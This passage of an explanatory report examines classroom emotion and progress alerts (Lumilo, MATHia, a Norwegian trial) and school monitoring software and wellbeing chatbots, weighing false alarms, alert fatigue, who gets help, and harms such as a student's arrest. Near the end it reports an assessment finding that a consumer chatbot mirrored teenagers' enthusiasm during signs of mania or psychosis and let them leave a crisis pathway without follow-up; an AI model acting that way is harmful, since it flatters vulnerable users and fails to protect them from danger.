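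An emotion reading is most useful when it differs from the teacher's own impression. If the system flags a quiet student she had assumed was fine, she may notice something new when she takes a quick look. A teacher who checks the display mainly to confirm a suspicion loses much of that benefit and gains confidence that may be unwarranted.

### When the student disagrees with the reading

In one episode from the Norwegian trial, a teacher questioned students whom the dashboard had flagged as disengaged, and gave them feedback even when they denied it. Their engagement readings then rose. The main teacher said that after she gave one boy feedback and instructions, the dashboard "confirmed a rise in his interest in the task".

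The rise is poor evidence that he had been disengaged or that the feedback helped. There are at least three other explanations:

- The software flagged students whose readings were low compared with their own average, so the next readings were likely to be higher whatever the teacher did.
- Skin conductance, which the software used to estimate engagement, rises with many kinds of arousal. A thirteen-year-old may well become more aroused when a teacher comes over and suggests that he isn't paying attention.
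- If the system misread the boy the first time, it could misread him again. The teacher needed some other evidence, such as his program or what he said about it.

Whether she should have believed the students depends largely on how often the alerts are correct, because their denials are weak evidence by themselves. Few students will tell a teacher that they have stopped trying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of disengaged students and 95% of the others deny being disengaged when asked, and that only 20% of alerts are correct, as at the looser threshold in the earlier example. Of 100 flagged students, 14 disengaged ones and 76 engaged ones would then deny being disengaged. The chance that a student who denies it is disengaged is 14 in 90, or about 16%.

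The denial has barely changed the estimate from its initial 20%, but the student is still very probably telling the truth because the alert was weak evidence. If the detector's alerts were correct 60% of the time, the estimate after his denial would be 42 in 80, or about 53%, and the teacher would have some reason to doubt him. Possaghi and colleagues didn't measure how often their alerts were right, so she couldn't know how much to doubt his denial.

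The feedback may have done no harm. It was a minor suggestion about a robot program, and the boy may have been glad of it. The greater risk is that the teacher concludes from the episode that the dashboard is a better guide to what her students think and feel than the students themselves, and stops asking them.

The paper offers some support for that conclusion, arguing that struggling students may miscommunicate how they feel and that data from the body and face can make up for missing or inauthentic expression. It also warns that raw numbers lead to oversimplified conclusions and that teachers must interpret them critically. One teacher wasn't very concerned about accuracy because they thought a person should always interpret the data. In this episode, a person did interpret the data and even asked the students, but their answers didn't change what she did.

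### What the students reported

The students' questionnaire suggests mild discomfort at most. They rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Students asked | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The wristband bothered me during the task | 32 | 2.13 |
| I behaved differently because of the wristband | 32 | 2.00 |
| I could use a wristband for learning on more occasions | 32 | 3.50 |
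| The webcam bothered me during the task | 44 | 1.89 |
| I could use a webcam for learning on more occasions | 44 | 2.43 |
| The thought that the teacher could see what I felt bothered me | 44 | 2.49 |

Few students seem to have minded the webcam at the time, but they weren't keen to use one again. The idea of the teacher seeing their feelings bothered them more than either device did. Possaghi and colleagues call the average rating for this concern low, but students' answers varied. The standard deviation was 1.19, which would be impossible if everyone had answered 3 or below, so some students must have agreed that the idea bothered them.

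The averages also leave out or dilute the views of some of the students who matter most. The main teacher said "one or two" students refused to take part because of the data collection, and she thought they felt uneasy about privacy. Only the 32 students who wore a wristband answered the questions about it, so those figures exclude anyone who refused one. All 44 students answered the questions about the webcam, but only the groups with wristbands received laptops for recording faces, so some of the students who weren't bothered by the webcam may never have had their faces recorded.

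The teachers noticed more unease than the questionnaire suggests. One supporting teacher said students disliked the idea of being constantly observed, which made them self-conscious and less natural with their teammates. The main teacher said some were afraid to show that they couldn't do everything correctly, although the dashboard displayed only feelings. The supporting teacher also saw a benefit, because students seemed to take the task more seriously when a "high-tech" tool was involved. If so, part of any improvement may come from being watched and may fade as the equipment becomes familiar.

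Possaghi and colleagues also found that students who had more fun were slightly more bothered by the teacher seeing their feelings (rho = 0.32, p = 0.033). They suggest that showing stronger emotions made these students more aware of being observed. That is possible, but the finding was one of 18 correlations between students' experience of the activity and their views on the camera and the teacher, and about one in twenty would be statistically significant by chance.

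### What a well-timed question reveals

A teacher can also treat a reading as just a reason to go and talk to the student. Baker, Ocumpaugh and colleagues tried this in *Affect-Targeted Interviews for Understanding Student Frustration* (2021), with researchers interviewing the students instead of teachers. The students were using Betty's Brain, a program in which they teach a computer character by drawing a map of causes and effects. When the software detected a change in a student's affect that interested the researchers, it signalled an interviewer in the classroom to talk to that student straight away.

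The researchers sorted the students' answers into themes and compared them with the readings. Students often talked about how difficult the task was, how helpful they found the system and what strategy they were using. When students found the task difficult, they tended to shift from engaged concentration to frustration, and they then tried various strategies.

Teachers have good reason to ask before helping, because two students with the same "frustrated" reading may be in quite different positions. One may already have found a new approach and need only time, while the other may have decided that the program's hints are useless.

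Teachers may get worse answers than interviewers, who don't mark students' work and can spend several minutes with one student without neglecting the rest of the class. Wording also matters. "What are you trying now?" lets the student describe her own situation, while "The computer says you're frustrated" invites her to agree or argue.

*SensEmo* (2024) estimates emotions from students' smartwatches and advises the teacher on pace, for example to speed up when most of the class appears bored. The teacher can follow this advice without asking students why they feel that way. Tests with 22 student volunteers gave an accuracy of 88.9% for recognising emotions, and preliminary experiments suggested that the system could improve learning and mood. But a class can be bored because it got lost earlier in the lesson, and speeding up would then make the lesson even harder to follow. A teacher could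 avoid that mistake by first asking two or three students, which would take less than a minute.

### Ignored alerts

People may trust an automated system too much or stop paying attention to it. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with such systems, called these "misuse" and "disuse", and observed that false alarms often cause disuse. Hospitals have long had this problem. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

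There is little direct evidence on how often teachers ignore emotion alerts. Maier notes in *How To Use Teacher Dashboards To Support Learning* that teachers sometimes largely ignore the information in displays of learning progress. They have an even better excuse to ignore emotion alerts. If only one alert in five is correct, a teacher who ignores them all will be right about four out of five flagged students and will feel they are using good judgement.

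Frequent readings make the problem worse. *Analyzing Adaptive Scaffolds that Help Students Develop Self-Regulated Learning Behaviors* (2022) describes detectors in Betty's Brain, used with 98 sixth-grade students, that estimate five states every 20 seconds. At that rate, a class of thirty would produce 4,500 readings in a 50-minute lesson, compared with 300 in the earlier example. If the software sent an alert for every reading above the looser threshold, the teacher would get about 800, or 16 a minute. Any usable system has to discard or combine most of its readings, and whoever writes the rule for this decides which students the teacher is not alerted to.

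Short trials are unlikely to reveal alert fatigue. The Norwegian teachers used their dashboard for part of a three-day project, while it was new and the researchers were interested in their opinions. A teacher who had seen the same red icons for more than a term might behave differently. The Emodash study lasted eight weeks, but its tutors read the display after the lesson, when it couldn't interrupt them.

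Ignoring an alert can also be the right decision. A teacher may see the alert, remember that the student always frowns at fractions, and carry on. An observer who counts visits to desks will record this the same way as an alert the teacher never noticed. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to ask the teacher soon afterwards, as Kasepalu and colleagues did in Estonia.

### Extra work

The Norwegian teachers found the dashboard easy to read but the equipment hard to manage. One supporting teacher said that handling all the components alone was "not straightforward", and another adult might be needed in the room. Somebody had to start the software, connect the wristbands and notice when one stopped working. In one case a student reported the fault. Four adults were there to share this work, more than most schools can provide for an ordinary lesson.

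Teachers may spend more time preparing the lesson than they save by walking around less. The wristbands were also expensive, and the teachers recognised that wearing them makes children responsible for them, although the main teacher thought this could teach children to look after borrowed things.

Log-based detection avoids most of this work because students only have to use the learning software. The Emodash tutors had another advantage because they already had to write a report after each lesson. The dashboard gave them material for that report, whereas a teacher who gets a live alert has to fit in a new task.

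## Does the follow-up help students, and which students get it?

In a 2018 classroom experiment with Lumilo, glasses that show the teacher a symbol above each student's head, students learned more when their teachers received live alerts about their work. Those who knew least at the start benefited most. Students also learned more when the teacher wore glasses without alerts than when the teacher wore none, perhaps partly because they felt watched. The alerts showed who was stuck, idle or misusing hints, not what anyone felt. The evidence on emotion alerts is much weaker; Aslan and colleagues, for instance, studied only two classes, without random assignment.

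### What progress alerts can tell us about emotion alerts

According to *Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), Lumilo treats students as idle if they do nothing in the software for two minutes, as struggling if they try three or more times to master a skill without success, and as doing well if fewer than 20% of their last ten actions were errors. These alerts mostly describe events that the software records directly. The record can hardly be wrong that a student did nothing in the software for two minutes, although it doesn't show whether she was thinking, chatting or miserable. A "frustrated" reading from emotion recognition may not show the cause either, and it can also be wrong about whether the student is frustrated.

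The experiment suggests that teachers can use live alerts while running a lesson, and that short visits may be enough. In trial lessons before the experiment, teachers spent about 24 seconds per visit. Often they asked "So what should you do next?" or told the student that she could manage the rest alone, and didn't explain any maths.

Even 24-second visits take up much of a lesson when most alerts are wrong. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, a teacher who visited every flagged student would spend about 17 minutes of a 50-minute lesson on the 43 or so false alarms and about 4 minutes on the 10 or 11 correct alerts. That would leave less time for the other students, so the benefit found with Lumilo could shrink or disappear.

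A log-based "frustrated" reading may rely on some of the same events as a "struggling" alert, such as repeated errors, so it might help students for the same reason even if the word "frustrated" adds no useful information. To find out whether the emotion label helps, researchers would have to compare teachers who receive both kinds of alert with teachers who receive only the "struggling" alerts.

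### The Lumilo experiment

Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, describe how eight maths teachers and 18 middle-school classes took part. All the classes used Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system for linear equations. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions:

- No glasses: the teacher walked around and looked over students' shoulders as usual.
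- Simple glasses: the teacher could select a student and see her screen from a distance, but received no alerts or analysis.
- Full Lumilo: the teacher also received the alerts and could open details of what a student was struggling with.

(Tes' *‘Smart’ glasses for teachers help pupils learn*, a news report from 2018, says that the simple glasses still gave alerts, but the researchers' own account says they showed no analytics.)

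Students took a 15-minute test, worked with Lynnette for two lessons while their teacher helped them, and then took another 15-minute test. The study included 343 students, but the researchers excluded 57 who missed at least one day, which is why some accounts mention more than 300 students and others 286.

Students learned more with full Lumilo than in either of the other conditions. The comparison was demanding because every class had a tutoring system of a kind that had already done well in earlier studies. The researchers also assigned conditions within each teacher's set of classes, which reduces the risk that the best teachers all ended up with the full version. Some risk remains because, with 18 classes, at most five of the eight teachers can have taught in all three conditions.

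With full Lumilo, teachers spent much more time with students who had scored poorly on the first test. These students improved more than low scorers in the other two conditions, while high scorers did about equally well in all three. Without the alerts, students who already knew more tended to learn more from the tutoring system. Full Lumilo reduced that advantage and left a smaller gap between students at the end.

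Low scorers often improve on a second test anyway, but that would happen in all three conditions, so it can't explain why they improved more in one of them. The change in teachers' attention is a more likely explanation, but it isn't proven. The researchers randomly assigned the glasses, not the visits, and teachers may have used the information in other ways, such as giving better hints.

The experiment has some limits:

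- It lasted two lessons and tested one topic, so it doesn't show whether the gains lasted or whether teachers would still respond to the alerts after a term.
- There were only about six classes per condition.
- The 57 excluded students made up 17% of the total. If weaker students were absent more often, the results say less about the group that seemed to benefit most.
- The teachers had at least five years' experience of middle-school maths and had used tutoring systems before.
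- The researchers had refined Lumilo in four pilot studies with 14 teachers and 304 students, checking each time whether it sent teachers to the students who needed them. A display that nobody has tested in this way may not work as well.

### Glasses without alerts

Compared with no glasses, the simple glasses produced more than half the learning gain that full Lumilo did, according to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*. The alerts and analysis therefore accounted for less than half of the full gain.

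One explanation is that students behaved differently because they thought the teacher could see what they were doing. Tes reports that they were less likely to "game" the software even when the teacher had only the simple glasses. Gaming means getting through problems without trying to learn, for example by guessing until right or clicking through hints. The researchers suggested that monitoring might have had a "motivational effect".

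Being watched may not explain the whole gain, because the simple glasses also let teachers see students' work from across the room. In The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers*, a teacher who used Lumilo describes telling a student from a distance about a missing negative sign. A teacher with the simple glasses could have done the same after looking at the right screen. Students may also have made more effort because the headset was new and researchers were in the room. Separating these effects would require another condition in which the teacher wears a headset that students know is switched off.

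Holstein suspects the gains from monitoring would fade as the novelty wore off. He advises schools not to use the result as a reason to monitor students more, and told The Hechinger Report that he wouldn't encourage "the feeling of being policed by the teacher".

Emotion alerts could similarly change students' behavior by making them feel watched, which is another reason for caution about the fall in boredom that Aslan and colleagues found. But the change may not help students in the same way. When a student stops guessing because the teacher can see her screen, she gives up a habit that was keeping her from learning. If she knows that a camera is monitoring her for boredom, she can look interested while staying just as bored, which makes the teacher's information less accurate.

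New experiments may give a clearer estimate of the alerts' own effect. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a three-year project that runs until June 2027 and is funded by the research arm of the US education department. About 60 maths classes will take part in its pilots and experiments. One experiment will compare live information with information that doesn't update during the lesson. Another will test whether it helps to add suggestions about whom to help and how.

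Teachers in every condition will use some version of the new glasses, so students should feel about equally watched, and differences in learning should come mainly from the information or advice. The researchers also plan to measure students' sense of belonging, but without an unmonitored group, the experiments can't show whether monitoring itself weakens it.

### Looking, checking and visiting

When a teacher responds to an alert, it isn't obvious which part of the response helps. The data from the Lumilo experiment offer some clues. Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues, in *Teacher Noticing and Student Learning in Human-AI Partnered Classrooms*, analysed 173 of the students, from ten classes taught by six teachers. For each student, they counted three things:

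- how often the teacher looked at her
- how often the teacher opened the detailed screen about her work, which they call a "deep dive"
- how often the teacher came within four feet of her

Students learned more if the teacher had opened their detailed screen more often. These "deep dives" accounted for 3.1% of the variation in learning gains beyond what prior knowledge, use of the tutor and the other factors in the model explained. Looks and visits added nothing significant once the model included deep dives. The researchers had expected visits to have the strongest link with learning, because students are most likely to notice a visit.

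The teachers may have used the details to see what a student was getting wrong and give more useful help. They may not have visited the student to do this, since some teachers helped from across the room. A visit could also be unrelated to difficulty, such as when a teacher congratulated a student or glanced at a student's screen in passing.

The link is weak evidence that opening the screen caused more learning. After the lessons, teachers said they sometimes checked several high-achieving students in a row to see how far the class had got. The analysis also used the same data to choose which measures to keep in the model and to test them, which tends to make the surviving link look more certain than it is.

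It is also unclear which students the teachers looked up most. Karumbaiah and colleagues say in their discussion that teachers tended to look up students with more prior knowledge, but the correlation was small and not statistically significant. Teachers more often looked up students who took longer over each step, and those students tended to start with less prior knowledge.

If the details do help, camera-based emotion alerts are at a disadvantage, because a camera records the student's face and not her errors.

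### Going back to the same students

Jin and colleagues studied how teachers distribute their help over a school year. They first interviewed nine middle-school maths teachers, with classes of 10 to 36 students, and showed them a video of Lumilo. The teachers said they tried to spread their attention fairly. One said that students a teacher had already helped twice in a lesson probably needed separate help later. Teachers most often ranked idleness and misuse of the software as the strongest reasons to visit a student. They liked seeing who was doing well, but said it rarely led to more than brief praise.

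The researchers then looked at what teachers did, using records of 1.4 million actions by 339 students in MATHia, a widely used maths tutoring system. The students came from 14 classes in ten American schools. Their teachers had a dashboard that showed live progress, with a "Mark as Helped" button to press after helping someone.

Teachers logged help in 2.6% of sessions (one student's work in one lesson) for students they hadn't helped before, and in 6.8% for students they had. Much of this difference may come from students who regularly need or ask for more help. After the researchers adjusted for idle time, class size and lasting differences between students and between classes, earlier help still raised the odds of more help by 32%. That would raise a 2.6% chance of help to about 3.4%, a much smaller increase than the raw difference.

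Idle time had a stronger effect within a lesson, as the teachers had said it would. From one lesson to the next, the pattern was different:

| In one session | In the next session |
|---|---|
| The teacher helped the student | More likely to get help again; no clear change in idling or in the number of new skills |
| The student was idle | More likely to be idle again; slightly less likely to get help |
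| The student learned new skills | Slightly less likely to get help |

Teachers seem to have treated idleness as a momentary problem, though some students were repeatedly idle. The paper gives no equivalent results for struggling students, although the researchers had software to detect struggle and the teachers said they looked for it.

#### How long the benefit lasted

Students learned slightly more new skills in sessions when they got help, but getting help didn't predict how many they would learn in the next session. Jin and colleagues conclude that the benefits they could measure were largely confined to the session in which students got help. Even the evidence for that benefit is weak, because a longer session gives a student more time both to get help and to practise.

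The study could also have missed a lasting benefit. Teachers tend to help students who are having difficulty, and those students might have learned even less in the next lesson without the visit. The next lesson may also have been on a different topic.

Another problem is how the study measured learning. It counted a skill as newly learned when a statistical model first put a student's chance of answering correctly above 80%. The model calculated this chance from the student's general level, the difficulty of the skill and how often she had practised it. Getting more problems right wouldn't get her to 80% any sooner, so a teacher's visit that cleared up a misunderstanding would count only if she also did more problems.

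Practice also raised the model's estimate very slowly. Going from 70% to 80% would take about 59 attempts at the same skill. For many of the "new" skills, the estimate was probably already high at the student's first attempt.

#### What the logs leave out

Teachers logged help in only 364 of 9,565 sessions, or about 4%, even though the researchers had chosen classes where teachers used the button relatively often. Teachers surely helped many more students than that. If they were more likely to press the button for students they were already watching, the logs would overstate how often they returned to the same students. The logs could also understate it, since a teacher who is constantly beside one student may stop recording each visit.

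Jin and colleagues also write that in the average session about half of the students receive all the help. This doesn't fit their counts, which imply fewer than one logged visit per class per lesson, so the figure may describe the whole year. Some of that inequality would arise by chance, since 364 helped sessions spread at random over 339 students would leave about a third of the students with none.

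### When alerts change who gets help

Teachers in the Lumilo and MATHia studies had live information about their students, but only the Lumilo experiment included a comparison with teachers who didn't. It found that the alerts directed teachers' attention to students who knew less. Jin and colleagues cite a study by Knoop-van Campen, Wise and Molenaar in which dashboards made teachers' feedback more even across students at different levels. Some MATHia students still got repeated help when their teacher had a dashboard, but the data don't show whether the dashboard made this more or less common.

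An alert can correct a teacher's habits when it identifies students the teacher would otherwise overlook. Lumilo could do this because a quiet student who keeps making errors produces the same data as a noisy one. After using it, one teacher said, "I wouldn't have known this student was doing this at this time." Software that reads faces may miss the same students teachers do, because both rely on visible signs.

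Suppose two students each need help ten times in a term. One shows her feelings openly, and the teacher notices five of those times without software. The other is quiet, and the teacher notices only one. The table shows the effect of adding either a camera-based detector, which catches 80% of the first student's difficulties and 20% of the second's, or a log-based detector, which catches 60% of each student's. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that the teacher acts on every alert and that the detector's misses are unrelated to the teacher's.

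| | Expressive student | Quiet student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Teacher with camera-based alerts | 9 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| Teacher with log-based alerts | 8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

Both students get more help with either detector, but the camera widens the gap between them and the logs narrow it. A real teacher also has limited time, so the extra visits to the expressive student might leave less time for the quiet one. Logs can also mislead. A student who works slowly and carefully on the wrong idea may not trigger an alert for some time, and one who has left the software to ask a friend for help may look idle.

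Habits can also influence which alerts a teacher follows. The Norwegian teacher who checked whether the dashboard agreed with her suspicion about one boy was already paying attention to him. If the software often misreads his face, it will keep flagging him and she will keep visiting him, and each visit will make him seem more like someone who needs watching. A quiet student beside him may have no alerts and no history of help, so nothing prompts the teacher to check on that student.

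Jin and colleagues suggest that dashboards could list students who have had few visits, discourage repeated visits to the same person, or prompt the teacher to check on everyone at the start of a lesson. These measures don't depend on reading emotions and could help the students detectors miss. Jin and colleagues haven't tested them, and they accept that returning to the same students may be right if those students need more help. In the Lumilo experiment, teachers narrowed the gap in test scores by giving more time to students who knew less. A dashboard that pushed them to divide their time equally could have made the gap narrow less.

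## What happens when the signal is a sign of serious distress?

Thousands of American school districts use software that scans students' writing for signs that they may hurt themselves or someone else. An alert usually goes to a counsellor or an administrator, who decides what to do. Some alerts have brought students help within hours. Many others concerned homework or jokes, and after one of these, police jailed a 13-year-old overnight. No independent study has shown that the software reduces suicides. Some schools also offer a wellbeing chatbot, which is the closest they come to a machine that responds to a distressed student on its own. The school services that did best in a 2026 safety assessment still rely on people for serious cases.

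### From a typed sentence to a phone call

Suppose the girl with the fraction problems is at home at nine in the evening, writing in a shared document on her school laptop. She types, "I don't want to be here any more." She might mean that she wants to leave her school or town, or that she no longer wants to live.

Monitoring software such as Gaggle, Securly or GoGuardian's Beacon could scan that sentence, even if a student wrote it at home. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring to American schools. Twelve said they monitor students around the clock, wherever the students are. They get access through school accounts, browser extensions or programs on the laptop.

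The software first has to classify the sentence as worrying or not. GoGuardian began by matching keywords, which produced thousands of unnecessary alerts, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). The company then added AI techniques that it said were more accurate. Unlike a keyword list, a trained model can use the surrounding text to help distinguish a phrase in a diary from the same phrase in an essay about a novel, though it may still get the meaning wrong.

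Six of the 14 companies said they had employees who then check the alert. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without reviewers, but Gaggle says it combines AI with "trained human reviewers". The researchers collected the websites' contents in early 2024 and didn't test the services, so a school should ask the company directly. A reviewer can dismiss the alert about the essay on the novel, but he has never met the girl and can't tell what she meant.

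The school then receives an alert with her name and the flagged text. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* reports that ten companies send alerts to chosen administrators after hours, and ten have staff on call to support them. Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, said they contact the police "as needed". Otherwise, someone at the school decides whether to speak to the girl in the morning, ring her parents tonight or ask the police to go to the house.

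EdSurge's *With Teens Comfortable Confiding in AI, Should Schools Embrace It* (2026) describes an alert from Alongside, a chatbot service that also notifies school staff. At about 7 p.m., Brittani Phillips, a school counsellor in Putnam County, Florida, saw a "severe" alert on her phone about an eighth-grade boy. She spent the evening on the phone with his mother, trying to find out what was going on and how vulnerable he was, and she called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and makes a point of greeting her in the hall. Phillips believes the episode built trust with the family.

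Nobody can know what would have happened without the alert. But the help also depended on Phillips checking her phone, reaching the mother and knowing what to ask.

### How many alerts concern real trouble?

Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts that keep their own records. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. The Gaggle software sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms about homework. One student said the software flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health".

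That leaves a little over a third that deserved some attention, which is better than the one in five in the earlier classroom example. But those alerts could concern anything from a quarrel to an emergency. Officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if there were 60 of these in the same ten months, they would make up only 5% of the alerts.

Counts from different districts are hard to compare. AP News' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025) reports that monitoring software in Vancouver, Washington, flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the total. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 students. Vancouver's figure is about 80 times as high, more likely because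 Polk's safety officers saw only the most serious alerts than because Vancouver's students are that much more troubled.

Totals from vendors need even more care. Business Insider mentions a company that claimed to have detected 5,000 self-harm or suicide situations among students in one week. That is a count of what the software flagged, so we can't tell from it how many of those students an adult found to be in danger.

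By February of the 2025–26 school year, Phillips had received 19 severe alerts from Alongside, which had 393 active users at her school. Some students may have caused more than one. She says that middle-school boys occasionally trigger an alert by typing an invented report of abuse to see whether she will follow it up. She can't safely ignore these messages, because any report could be true.

A counsellor in Vancouver told AP that even a false alarm opens a conversation. That can do some good if the student gets a private chat with somebody she likes, but schools don't always respond so gently.

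### When the follow-up does the harm

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. In a chat linked to her school email account, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. According to the family's lawsuit, her parents couldn't talk to her until the next day.

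Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told AP that the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, and sending an alert to a person does little good if that person isn't free to decide it was a joke.

The Polk County alerts led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, about one for every seven alerts. Florida's Baker Act allows the authorities to have a person's mental health evaluated against her will if she poses a risk to herself or others. Some of these students may have needed that. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, says that a very high number of children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging. The published figures don't show how the 72 students fared.

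Under the decision rule used earlier for automatic responses, *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*), an alert can justify a conversation without justifying a police visit. Suppose, using invented values, that reaching a student in immediate danger does 1,000 units of good, an unnecessary conversation does 5 units of harm, and an unnecessary police visit does 300. The conversation is worthwhile if more than 0.5% of alerts concern a student in immediate danger, but the police visit is worthwhile only if more than 23% do. If the true figure is 5%, staff should talk to every flagged student but shouldn't send the police because of an alert alone. The estimate may then change if the student tells staff more, or if nobody at her house answers the phone all evening.

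Responses also affect whether students will confide in adults later. The boy in Putnam County greets his counsellor, while the girl in Tennessee was still "terrified" two years later of meeting the officers who arrested her. Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common. But a student who has heard about an arrest may well stop writing about her feelings on a school laptop, leaving the software nothing to detect.

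### Does monitoring prevent suicides?

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed parents, advocates and school staff, among others, about the software. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), finds "limited understanding about how such programs work". According to K-12 Dive, RAND concluded that the software is potentially useful but that nobody has studied its accuracy enough. According to The Independent, RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and no independent study has shown that surveillance technology measurably lowers student suicide rates.

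An effect on suicides would be very hard to detect, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean that the software fails. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 students die by suicide in a year. In a district the size of Polk County, chance alone would usually move the yearly number between about 4 and 16, so nobody could notice if monitoring reduced the average from 10 to 8. To detect a 20% reduction reliably, researchers would need to compare about 3.5 million monitored students with as many unmonitored ones for a year.

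The companies may have enough customers for such a study. GoGuardian (2026) says it supports 25 million students, half of all American schoolchildren, and Gaggle says it safeguards more than 6 million. GoGuardian's figure seems to include students at schools that use its other products, such as web filters. Researchers would also need a fair comparison group, perhaps districts that had signed up but not yet started.

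Schools could answer simpler questions much sooner by recording how long it took to reach each flagged student, what the adult found, and whether the student was getting help a month later. A list of alerts doesn't show any of this.

### Chatbots that pass students to a person

Monitoring software scans text that students wrote for other purposes, while a wellbeing chatbot invites them to write about their troubles. The main character in one such chatbot, Alongside, is a llama called Kiwi that teaches coping skills. The company says that more than 200 American schools use the service and that prices start at about $10 per student per year. Phillips, who supports around 360 middle-school students, values it for routine problems such as break-ups because it leaves her more time for students close to a crisis.

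Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025), in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, describe what happened in early 2024 if a student seemed to be at risk:

1. Software screened everything the student typed for signs of self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, abuse or harassment.
2. If it detected a possible risk, the chatbot asked the student whether she was at risk of serious harm.
3. If she said yes, it asked what was happening and how serious it was, gave her the number of a 24-hour crisis line and helped her write a safety plan. Meanwhile, school staff received an automatic email and text message.
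4. If she said no, one of the company's clinicians read the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

The system offers the crisis number and the safety plan on its own, but they could help a student in serious distress a great deal and would do little harm if the student didn't need them. The system alerts a person at the same time, so the student doesn't have to rely on the chatbot alone.

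The system is weakest when a student answers no. She may have been joking, or she may be in danger and know that a yes will bring in adults. If she answers no at 7 p.m. on a Friday, the clinician may not read the chat until Saturday evening. The published description also has no step for a student who closes the app without answering.

Other services hand over at different points:

| Service | Who replies to the student | When another person gets involved | Who that person is |
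|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | A human wellbeing coach; AI suggests replies and flags concerns | A person is there from the start | The coach |
| Alongside | A chatbot | The student confirms a serious risk, or denies one that the software suspected | School staff if she confirms it; a company clinician if she denies it |
| Gaggle's ReachOut AI | A chatbot | A message suggests a safety concern | The company's crisis counsellors |
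| Wysa's version for young people | A chatbot | The student clicks to call a crisis line, or does something similar | Staff at the school or counselling service, if it has bought that option |

Wysa's alert depends most on the student, who has to click for help before an adult hears about her. This protects her privacy, but the students counsellors worry about most may never ask for help.

Gaggle's advertisement for ReachOut AI promises students an "anonymous" space, yet in its invented sample conversation the chatbot replies, "I see you, Heather." A crisis counsellor can't ring Heather's parents without finding out who she is, so students should know before they start typing that the anonymity has limits.

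### Do the chatbots help?

Cohen and colleagues used a questionnaire scored from 0 to 40 to measure distress in students at five schools in Texas and New Mexico who had chatted with Alongside at least once after the introductory session. Among the 43 students who answered at the start and again a month later, the average score fell from 14.3 to 12.4, a statistically significant drop. Among the 85 who answered at the start and after three months, it fell from 14.7 to 14.1, which was not statistically significant. Of these 85 students, 10 improved by a clinically meaningful amount, 9 got worse by as much, and 66 did neither.

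The study had no comparison group, so even the fall after one month may have had other causes. More than 2,800 students signed in to the app, but so few stayed in the study that the main results rest on 43 and 85 of them. Some of the researchers also worked for the company. Students whose distress was high at the start improved more, but some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, as with the low scorers in the Lumilo experiment.

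The study also gives some evidence about whether a chatbot is a stepping stone to human help, as a youth adviser to the company claims in the EdSurge report. Students rated how helpful they thought individual therapy would be, from 1 to 10. The average went from 5.5 to 5.8 after one month in one group and from 6.7 to 6.2 after three months in the other, and neither change was significant. So the students didn't become clearly more hopeful about therapy, although some may still have been more willing to talk to a counsellor they knew.

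A chatbot could even make that less likely. Sam Hiner, director of the advocacy group Young People's Alliance, worries about students becoming emotionally attached to software. He thinks a chatbot shouldn't say things like "I'm proud of you", which imply that it has feelings. The version of Alongside that Cohen and colleagues studied used its language model to write validating remarks such as "I understand it must be hard to feel so alone". Noddings's objection to simulated care is stronger here than for a remark about fractions, because a lonely student may be looking for the very relationship that the software imitates.

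### What chatbots fail to notice

A handover works only if the software recognises that something is wrong. In 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's technology, and Stanford University's Brainstorm Lab tested mental health apps by posing as teenagers with various conditions. Prothero (2026), in *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*, reports that they rated Sonar as minimal risk and Alongside as low risk. Both apps serve schools and have people involved. Alongside had trouble spotting signs of eating disorders, but the company says it has since improved how it passes on such cases.

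The assessors rated Wysa's free consumer app "unacceptable". It matched users' enthusiastic tone when they showed signs of mania, psychosis or an eating disorder, and it let teenagers leave the suicide crisis pathway without any follow-up. Wysa's chief executive, Jo Aggarwal, denies that the app is unsafe. She points out that the assessors tested a self-help tool for adults, not the company's product for schools. The rating is therefore weak evidence about the school version, but teenagers can easily download the consumer one.

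The consumer apps also tended to miss what Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media calls "bread crumbs", though they were better at recognising obvious signs of distress. A student might mention on Monday that she isn't sleeping, on Wednesday that she has left the football team and on Friday that she has given away her headphones. A counsellor who heard all three would probably be worried, but software that analyses each message separately might not flag any of them.

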